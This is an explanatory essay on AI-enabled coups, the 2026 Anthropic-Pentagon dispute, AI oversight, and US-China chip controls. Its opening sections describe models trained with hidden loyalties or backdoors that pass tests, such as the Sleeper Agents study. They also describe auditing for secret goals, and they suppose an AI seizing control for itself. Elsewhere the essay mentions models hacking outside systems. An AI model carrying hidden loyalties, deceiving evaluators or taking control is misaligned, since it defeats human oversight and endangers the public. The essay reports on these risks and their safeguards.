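Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the worst case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought. They think a head of government, a military commander or the head of an AI company could take power using AI systems that outdo the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and military strategy. They describe three ways this could happen.

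A leader could replace soldiers, police and officials with AI systems that openly obey one person. Each replacement might look like an ordinary way to save money. Elected leaders who dismantle a democracy usually need years to fill the courts, the army and the ministries with supporters, as Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela, but a leader with an AI staff might only have to change the systems' instructions.

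Someone could also plant a hidden loyalty in a model, so that it behaves normally in tests but works for one person when an opportunity arises. A senior figure at an AI company would be well placed to do this, and the company might then sell the model to the army. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on to later models without any human engineer noticing.

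Experiments suggest that a hidden loyalty is technically possible and hard to remove. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. But auditors can sometimes find what a developer has hidden. Samuel Marks and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), had four teams investigate a model with a secret goal. The three teams that could study the model's inner workings and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

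The remaining route is exclusive access, where a few people at a company or agency could keep the best systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, invent weapons or break into other people's computers. If recursive self-improvement had put them far ahead, their systems could do the work of an enormous expert staff, and nobody outside would know what that work was.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and governments to require that military AI follow the law and not any individual's wishes. Armed forces should buy AI from several developers, so that one hidden loyalty can't compromise all their systems, and outside experts should audit models for such loyalties. Companies should keep records of how staff use the most powerful systems, publish what those systems can do, and give several independent bodies access to them.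 The researchers think these rules must be in place before AI can help much with a coup. Agreeing on them early is also easier, because nobody yet knows who would benefit from breaking them.

There are good reasons to doubt that a coup of this kind could succeed soon. Soldiers and police still make the arrests, and few armed robots can fight without them. A plotter six months ahead of rivals would have exclusive access for only that long. Rich democracies have also been very stable. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. But every ruler in that period needed the help of many people, so this record is weaker evidence about a ruler who did not.

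A plotter would also have to trust the AI system. A system able to take over a country on someone's behalf might keep control for itself, and this would be easier if the plotter had already removed the people who could check it. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one could try anyway and lose control to the AI.

The proposed safeguards also have drawbacks. If a model is to refuse illegal orders, someone must decide in advance how it will recognise them, and an army will not want to depend on a model that might mistake a lawful order for an unlawful one. A sudden coup seems unlikely in the next year or two. It seems more likely that models will gradually replace the people who might have objected, because that can happen without a conspiracy.

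### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government and the AI company Anthropic fought in public over whether the company could refuse certain uses of its Claude models. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, excluded using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement.

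These limits follow from Amodei's rule that democracies should not use AI in ways that make them more like their autocratic adversaries. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He worries about how few operators autonomous weapons need, but he would not ban them, because democracies may need them for defence. He suggests new laws to protect civil liberties, or even a constitutional amendment.

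The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argues that this standard is a problem because the law has not caught up with the technology. American agencies can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a full picture of the life of every person in the country. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was mostly practical, since he thought current models were too unreliable to control them.

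Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, denied that the department wanted to do either of these things. He said the Pentagon would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. This argument is democratic as well as military, because voters elect the president and Congress pays for the armed forces, but nobody elected Amodei. Anthropic agreed that operational decisions belong to the military, and said its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

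The public learned of the dispute quickly. A Pentagon memo of 9 January set out the department's AI strategy, and officials used it to argue that they could ignore suppliers' usage policies. Reuters' *Pentagon clashes with Anthropic over military AI use sources say* reported the details on 29 January, citing anonymous sources. In mid-February, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official told a reporter that the Pentagon might cut Anthropic off and was making the same demand of four leading companies. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Amodei publicly refused two days later.

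The government went well beyond ending the contract. Fortune (2026) reported that Donald Trump ordered the whole federal government to stop working with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei said the government had never before applied that label to an American company. He also pointed out a contradiction, since the label implied that Claude was a danger to national security, but officials' threat to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to drop its limits implied that Claude was essential to it.

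Anthropic sued, and two courts reached opposite results under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms and criticising it. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the government could not, for instance, tell military contractors to avoid unrelated business with the company. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic and had no articulable basis for thinking that it would sabotage its model.

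On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This resembles the fear of hidden loyalties, but here the suspect is the supplier. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Lin's ruling remains in effect.

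The case may not be over. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and on 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant one, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. But the Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, so it has already replaced the supplier that refused, whatever the courts decide.

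The check therefore only partly worked. Within eight months, a company could say no, reporters could find out why, and a judge could rule against the government, but none of this stopped the government from getting what it wanted from other companies. The Decoder (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's three main rivals had already accepted the Pentagon's terms by February, and that an official said the other two were more flexible than Anthropic.

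Everyone was also arguing about which uses to permit, but nobody outside the Pentagon knows how it actually uses the models it has, except perhaps the suppliers, and they may not know either. A source in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) doubted that Anthropic could see enough of the Pentagon's operations to be comfortable with every use of its model. The companies' engineers may be a stronger check, at least while the companies still need them. In 2018 staff protests led Google to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and the companies reportedly feared similar protests in 2026.

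### Secret tests, dismissed researchers and a one-page pact

The government has been much less open about its own testing of AI models. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in Lawfare, argues that the result amounts to licensing. Yet in early November the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework, The Information reported. Officials may have good reason to hide the test questions, since developers could train their models to pass. It is harder to justify hiding who decides, by what rules, and whether a company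 can appeal. Without that information, the public cannot tell whether the government blocks a model because it is dangerous or because its maker has displeased the president.

Secrecy inside companies causes similar problems. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports Korbak as saying that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they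 feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot settle who is right, because the evidence is in OpenAI's files. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising a real concern. The law gives such employees limited help. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, protects some staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company. It does not list private evaluators among those they may tell. Whatever OpenAI's motives, employees elsewhere may well conclude that talking to an evaluator is risky.

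On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and mentions possible future laws only vaguely. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled. The same day, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, which is an argument against self-regulation.

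| Matter | What became public | Route | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's demands on AI suppliers | The terms and the disagreement, but not how the Pentagon uses AI | Anonymous sources, then statements and lawsuits | 20 days after the strategy memo |
| Warnings inside OpenAI | That executives had dismissed them | Newspaper investigation | Months |
| OpenAI's dismissals | Both accounts, but not the evidence | Company announcement and the researchers' letter | Company announced them itself |
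| Government testing framework | That it exists | Executive order | Details still secret about five months later |
| White House Accord | The full text | The president's announcement | None |

These delays are short compared with those in the Cold War scandals, but these cases were easier to expose. In the Pentagon dispute, each side gained something from publicity. The accord was a public event, and OpenAI could hardly have hidden the departure of three known researchers. Only the ignored warnings and the testing framework were secrets that someone had a strong interest in keeping. The warnings came out after the harm they concerned, and the framework's details still hadn't come out by early November.

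### Evaluators inside the companies

To counter secrecy inside companies, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, teams of outsiders, such as METR, who would get the same kind of access as a company's employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. The audit experiment with the secret goal supports this idea, because only the teams with deep access succeeded. Anthropic committed to the plan in September and has since begun working with such evaluators.

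Karpf doubts that voluntary evaluators can stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors inside large banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He has also seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the people at the next desk will eventually apply to join them, and that evaluators whom the industry pays equally well depend on the industry. Karpf expects something like the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved misleading accounts until Enron collapsed in 2001. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

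METR's October assessment of Anthropic gives some support to both sides, because METR published an uncomfortable finding but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind it.

Legal force would help, though the banking example is less encouraging than Karpf implies. In 2009 a confidential review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they watched, even though the law required that supervision. Carmen Segarra, an examiner the New York Fed assigned to Goldman Sachs, lost her job in 2012 after a disagreement over Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest. She later released secret recordings that showed her colleagues' caution. Evaluators probably need legal powers, secure funding and a right to publish, as well as a place to work inside the company.

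Amodei has since moved partway towards Karpf's position. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes writing embedded evaluators, risk assessments and outside audits into federal law. That would stop a company from dismissing the evaluators, but it would not by itself settle who pays them or where they work next.

### The condition of American democracy

All of these checks depend on courts, legislators and reporters, and two international rankings suggest that the American ones have weakened. The V-Dem Institute, at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks several thousand country experts to rate specific features of government, usually with at least five experts for each question and country. A statistical model then adjusts for the fact that some experts are stricter than others. In simplified form, V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index is

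0.25e + 0.25c + 0.5ec

where e is a rescaled score for elections and c is a score for the limits on the executive, such as courts, the legislature and individual rights. Because half the weight is on the product, good elections can't fully make up for weak limits. If e stayed at 0.8 while c fell from 0.9 to 0.6, the index would fall by about a quarter.

The actual American decline in 2025 was about that large. V-Dem's 2026 report puts the fall at 24 percent in one year, which took the United States from 20th to 51st among 179 countries. For the first time in more than 50 years, V-Dem does not class it as a liberal democracy, though it still classes it as an electoral one. The score for Congress's power to check the president fell the most, while the scores for elections held up.

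Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation based in Paris, ranked the United States 64th of 180 countries in 2026, down from 57th a year earlier. The ranking combines a count of abuses against journalists with a questionnaire for press specialists, covering politics, law, economics, society and safety.

Expert ratings are disputed. Andrew Little and Anne Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), found little sign of a worldwide decline in more objective measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and suggested that alarming news coverage may influence experts. Defenders of the ratings reply that leaders can weaken courts and harass the press long before they stop losing elections. A country's rank can also change because other countries' scores have changed. Still, a fall of this size in one year is hard to explain by the experts' mood alone.

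China is near the bottom of both lists, so the rankings do not disprove the claim that the United States would misuse a lead less than China would, but they weaken the reason for believing it. Drexler and Aschenbrenner trusted democracies because other institutions can stop a bad leader, and by V-Dem's measure the US legislature has become much less able to do so.

### One project or several

If a democracy leads in AI, it matters who inside the country controls the best systems. The government could run a single project, as it did for the atomic bomb, one company could pull far ahead, or several could compete, as they do now. Hadshar and Davidson compare one project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), which they call a rough research note. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly everything people's minds can.) They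 lean against merging the projects, mainly because it would concentrate power, and say nobody should be very confident that merging would be good.

A single government project has fewer systems to secure and could use the state's best protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, so foreign spies might start sooner and try harder. A very large project also has many employees and buildings through which they could get in. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would do more to keep models from criminals and small states than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying. The government could also give several companies strong protection, or require them to have it, without merging them.

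The effect on racing is just as uncertain. Merging the American projects would remove most of the competition between them, although teams inside one project can race each other. A law could also slow the companies down without merging them. Pooling their chips might increase the American lead over China, and a larger lead leaves more time for caution. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying to sabotage the American one, or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the chips. Bureaucracy might also slow the merged project. And if politicians had created the project to beat China, they would find it hard to pause it at the dangerous moment.

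More projects also mean more chances for something to go badly wrong. If each of five projects had an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 23 percent. The projects are not fully independent, since they use similar methods and learn from each other's accidents. But a single project would have an advantage on this risk if it stayed careful.

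The clearest difference is that a single government project would concentrate power. No rival would have the skill to notice a hidden loyalty, and no competitor would give everyone else access to something nearly as good. One president would control both the state and the best AI. The government could promise to share access and submit to oversight, but Hadshar and Davidson observe that these promises would only be policies, and a powerful project could later drop them. Separate companies give customers access to their systems because they would lose money otherwise.

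The note does not treat a single dominant company as a separate case, but much of the same reasoning applies. The company would have fewer defences than a state, and its executives could exploit exclusive access without having been elected. But the government would still be independent of the company and could regulate it, and employees could take complaints to officials outside the company. If one company were far enough ahead, though, its refusal to supply the army would come close to a veto over national policy, which the Pentagon said it would not accept.

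The Pentagon dispute suggests that competition among several companies protects the freedom to object but makes an objection less effective. Anthropic could refuse in public and go to court because it was separate from the government. An official with the same objection in a single government project could have resigned, or leaked classified information and risked prison. But because there were several companies, no one company's refusal bound the government.

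### The race to the top

Amodei believes that a company can also use a lead to improve its competitors, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He explains in his November essay that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, good candidates choose Anthropic because of it. He asks them to give their reason to the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and reporters can have a similar effect. He thinks a leading company has more influence over its competitors, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

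The history of safety policies partly supports Amodei. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger models to stronger safeguards, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within nine months. Hadshar and Davidson also see this kind of competition as a reason to have several projects, since rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Amodei's own evidence is weaker, because it consists of his recollections of recruitment, and Anthropic benefits if people believe that its success makes everyone safer.

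Recruits and customers can reward a company for restraint, but events in 2026 suggest how easily those rewards can fail to secure it. In February Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped a commitment to hold back more powerful models unless it already had adequate safeguards, partly because its rivals had not made the same commitment. That month it also refused the Pentagon's terms, which a competitor accepted, and the Pentagon, the most powerful customer in the country, punished it for its restraint.

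Karpf argues that Dario Amodei should not set the pace for AI. He accepts that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way, as it did with its scaling policy. He thinks an industry should not design its own regulation even when its leaders mean well, and this reasoning rules out any other company head too. He points instead to public bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which could enforce existing law more aggressively and hold companies liable for harm.

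Shifting the decision to the government is safer only if something also restrains the government. The Pentagon used its power over suppliers to remove limits on surveillance, and the administration runs its testing framework under rules it won't publish. A law could bind both companies and officials and require them to open their records to outside evaluators. Congress would have to pass that law and make the president obey it.

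## How is a lead in AI secured, and how does it leak away?

Frontier AI takes chips, electricity, talented people, money and ideas. A country that wants to stay ahead can increase its own supply of these or try to reduce its rival's.

China has plenty of most of the resources needed to develop AI. Chhabra (2025) notes in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. China keeps 80 to 100 percent more capacity than it needs, while American grids typically keep 15 percent more. China also trains far more scientists and engineers, but American companies have more revenue to hire them with. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang writes that many Chinese researchers move to the United States for the pay, the colleagues and the computing power.

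Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, compare China with a group of rich democracies they call the G7+. They judge China dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices and ahead in energy, and the G7+ dominant in chips, cloud computing and digital services. They rate the two sides equal in AI models, though a gap of half a year suggests that China is behind.

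Chips are the easiest input to deny a rival because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make well, all of them in the United States or friendly countries. Ideas, by contrast, spread through papers and people, and China makes its own electricity. Developers also need a huge number of chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the number used to train GPT-4 at about 25,000 and cites estimates that the figure could reach millions by 2030. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country that can't buy new ones falls behind even if it keeps its old ones.

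### The bottlenecks in chipmaking

Chipmakers print circuits with light, and light of a shorter wavelength prints finer lines. The narrowest line a machine can print in one pass is roughly

k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and k is a factor that engineers have reduced to about 0.3. The best machines that use deep ultraviolet light have a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, which gives lines about 43 nanometres wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, and with an NA of 0.33 they can print lines of about 12.

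Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and export restrictions stop it from selling them to China. Chinese factories can get finer lines out of older machines by printing each layer in several passes, but every pass adds cost and another chance of error. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC used older machines to make the 7-nanometre chip in a phone Huawei released in August 2023. According to Wilse-Samson's *High Technology Competition*, the phone stunned analysts, though only a small share of the chips reportedly worked. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, which produced the right light but had not yet made a working chip.

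Another bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked beside the processor. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. The processor has to read an AI model's parameters from memory over and over as the model generates text. Nvidia's H200 can read 4.8 trillion bytes a second, so it can read a model of 100 billion bytes at most 48 times a second, however fast its processor is. A Chinese chip with a good processor and slow memory would spend much of its time waiting for data.

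Companies such as Nvidia design chips and have a foundry make them. The foundry for the most advanced AI chips is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. A foundry can be deceived about its customer. American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei, but in 2024 it discovered that chips it had made for another Chinese company matched those in Huawei's AI processors.

These bottlenecks have kept Chinese production low. In a paper from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Feith estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China does much better in older kinds of chips. RealClearWire (2025) quotes a forecast by the research firm Yole Group that China will have 30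 percent of the world's foundry capacity by 2030, more than any other country.

### From CoCom to rented chips

Western governments tried to hold back the Soviet Union in a similar way. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which kept lists of goods that members would not sell to communist countries. No treaty bound the members, and each government enforced the controls itself. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg secretly sold machine tools and controllers to the Soviet navy for shaping quieter submarine propellers. The American government learned of the sale only after the machines were running.

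The Soviet Union copied American computers and stayed years behind in chips, but its planned economy was so bad at electronics that nobody can say how much of the lag CoCom's export controls caused. CoCom closed in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lets each member decide what to sell. Wilse-Samson points out that the Soviet economy was largely separate from the American one, whereas China's supply chains are closely tied to American industry.

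In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and how fast a chip exchanges data with others. It also restricted the tools for making advanced chips. Nvidia then designed the H800 for China, which computed as fast as the banned H100 on AI work but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* recounts how the government widened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024. The first expansion stopped sales of the H800, and the second covered high-bandwidth memory.

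The Biden administration's last rule, in January 2025, would have set up worldwide licensing. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) infers that one aim was to concentrate the training of large models in the United States and trusted partner countries. Industry and allies protested, and in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

Policy then shifted towards allowing sales. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the export limits, and three Chinese firms ordered more than 1.3 million of them, worth over $16 billion, according to Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*. The administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, then allowed sales again that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In December, soon after refusing to export Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, it also allowed sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's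 processing performance (a choice analysed in Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, 2025). Exporters had to certify that the sales would not reduce the supply for American customers, but Institute for Progress notes that the rule gave no method for working this out. Critics quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* warned that American companies might be paying for the Chinese AI that would replace them.

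All these rules covered where a chip was sent, so a Chinese company could still rent one in another country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of that gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) describes the rule as the work of the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

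"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's units are its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or roughly 15,800 units. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier developer needs. Data centres that work as one system count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between buildings. Those already above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

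The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies. The commerce secretary judged that these countries carry a higher than normal risk of passing chips on (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

### The compute gap in 2030

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, estimates the effects of two American policies. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all that is available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

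Under the looser policy, Trump makes deals with China, and Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. The ratio of American to Chinese compute peaks at seven in 2027 and then falls. Under the tighter policy, the government enforces its rules on chip rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, which doubles the ratio from six to 12 in 2027. After that, the ratio depends mainly on how fast China can expand its own chip production.

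| American policy | Growth in Chinese chip production | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | Slow | 7 | 5 |
| Looser | Fast | 7 | 3 |
| Tighter | Slow | 12 | 17 |
| Tighter | Fast | 12 | 5 |

Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who has influence at the White House will keep the United States from fully committing to either. It also considers stopping smuggling and unregulated renting a precondition for both. A government can't sell access on its own terms if customers can get the same thing by those routes.

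A ratio of compute can be turned into a rough lead in time. If the compute behind the best models grows by a factor g each year, a country with R times as much compute as its rival is ahead by

ln R / ln g

years. With g at 4, about the pace of the early 2020s, a ratio of 3 is worth around ten months, a ratio of 5 is worth 14, and a ratio of 17 is worth two years. This agrees with Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which values a tenfold advantage at one to two years. The formula assumes that both sides use their chips equally well and spend the same share of them on training. If growth in compute slows, each ratio is worth more time.

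### Do controls slow China or spur it?

Some of the best evidence that the chip controls constrain Chinese developers comes from the developers themselves. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", a remark the Institute for Progress quotes. Anthropic cites executives at other leading Chinese developers who say a chip shortage is holding them back, and notes that the people in China who call the controls futile are mostly officials and state media. Anthropic competes with these developers, but their executives had little reason to make American policy look effective.

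Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that tighter export controls would make China self-reliant sooner and that the United States would do better to keep it dependent on American chips. Some analysts with no commercial interest in chip sales partly agree. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting leadership, and wants narrower restrictions and steady investment in American innovation. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* adds that capable Chinese models such as DeepSeek's show how far companies can adapt to a chip shortage.

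China was pursuing self-reliance well before 2022, however. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and announced its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015. Astral Codex Ten argues that China would use American chips while still developing its own, as it has with earlier foreign technologies. It also finds no good evidence that Chinese models need less compute than American ones of the same quality. Anthropic argues that better algorithms don't replace compute, because researchers need compute to discover them.

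Rhodium Group's figures help show how much depends on whether Huang is right. Suppose that tighter controls would cause fast growth in Chinese chip production, and that looser ones would keep it slow. The ratio in 2030 would then be 5 under either policy. Tighter controls would have given the United States a much bigger advantage in the years before, but would leave China with an industry that American rules could not restrict. If controls have little effect on Chinese production, the tighter policy gives a ratio of 17 instead of 5 if production grows slowly, or 5 instead of 3 if it grows fast. The case for selling therefore rests mostly on what happens after 2030, and someone who expects AI to do most AI research within two years will care much more about 2027.

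The argument about dependence has another weakness. A chip that China has already bought will keep working whatever Washington does next, so the seller can only threaten to withhold future chips. Renting gives more control, because the owner of a data centre can cut a customer off in the middle of a training run. That is an argument for the part of Rhodium Group's looser policy that has Chinese customers rent chips from American cloud companies.

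### What China can withhold

China can exploit bottlenecks of its own. It refines around 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals that go into the magnets in motors, missiles and disk drives. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of them. The next month, Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week because it had run out of magnets. In October, China announced much broader rules that would have covered some foreign goods containing even a small amount of Chinese rare earths.

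That threat worked, at least for a time. Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in which China suspended the new rules for a year. The United States suspended a measure that would have extended export bans to companies majority-owned by firms already on its blacklists. Chhabra says China wants a bargain in which it grants licences for basic materials while America supplies its most advanced technology.

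Beijing can also hurt individual companies. In 2023 it barred critical infrastructure operators from buying many of Micron's memory chips, and in 2025 its regulators accused Nvidia of breaking competition law and discouraged Chinese firms from buying its H20 chips. Refusing chips that Chinese developers wanted slowed Chinese AI in the short run but guaranteed customers for Huawei. Rich countries could build their own rare earth mines and refineries, though that would probably take most of a decade.

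### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Wang puts the American advantage in compute at about seven to one, which by the formula above should be worth around 17 months, but the lead in models is closer to half a year. Some of the difference comes from how the two sides use their chips, since American companies use much of their compute to serve customers and the rest is split among several rivals. Some also comes from what China gets from the United States without paying the full cost.

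Smuggling can be as simple as a company in Southeast Asia ordering servers and sending them on to China. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) found traces of this in trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. The mismatch alone proves little, because China counts where a server was made and Taiwan counts where it went first. Prices are stronger evidence, because servers entering China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far too much for ordinary machines. Nanos, Patel and Sherman put the value of such shipments in 2026 at about $11 billion or more.

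Using other data as well, Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be about a million H100s. SemiAnalysis sells much of the data behind this estimate to subscribers, so outsiders can check only part of it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Institute for Progress had earlier projected that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, but only ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate.

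The Megaspeed affair drew attention to the problem in November 2026. US officials were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Johnson cites reports that Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, had helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. Leaks then revealed that she had a personal relationship with Jensen Huang and that officials suspected her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Rhodium Group describes later reports that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS, and had delayed blacklisting Megaspeed for months although the treasury secretary and others wanted it to act.

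Huang resigned at the board's request and returned on 23 November. The same day, the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) quotes his prepared remarks to Congress, in which he said he had not believed that Alice Huang was a spy and did not think he had ever given her confidential information. He told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed smuggling was taking place, PBS News reported. Nvidia says it complied with the law, and Newsweek reported that a Justice Department official had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

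BIS has few means of finding smuggled chips. Astral Codex Ten puts the agency's budget for work on chips at about $50 million a year. One proposal is to make chips report their location. A trusted server would send a chip a coded message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner.

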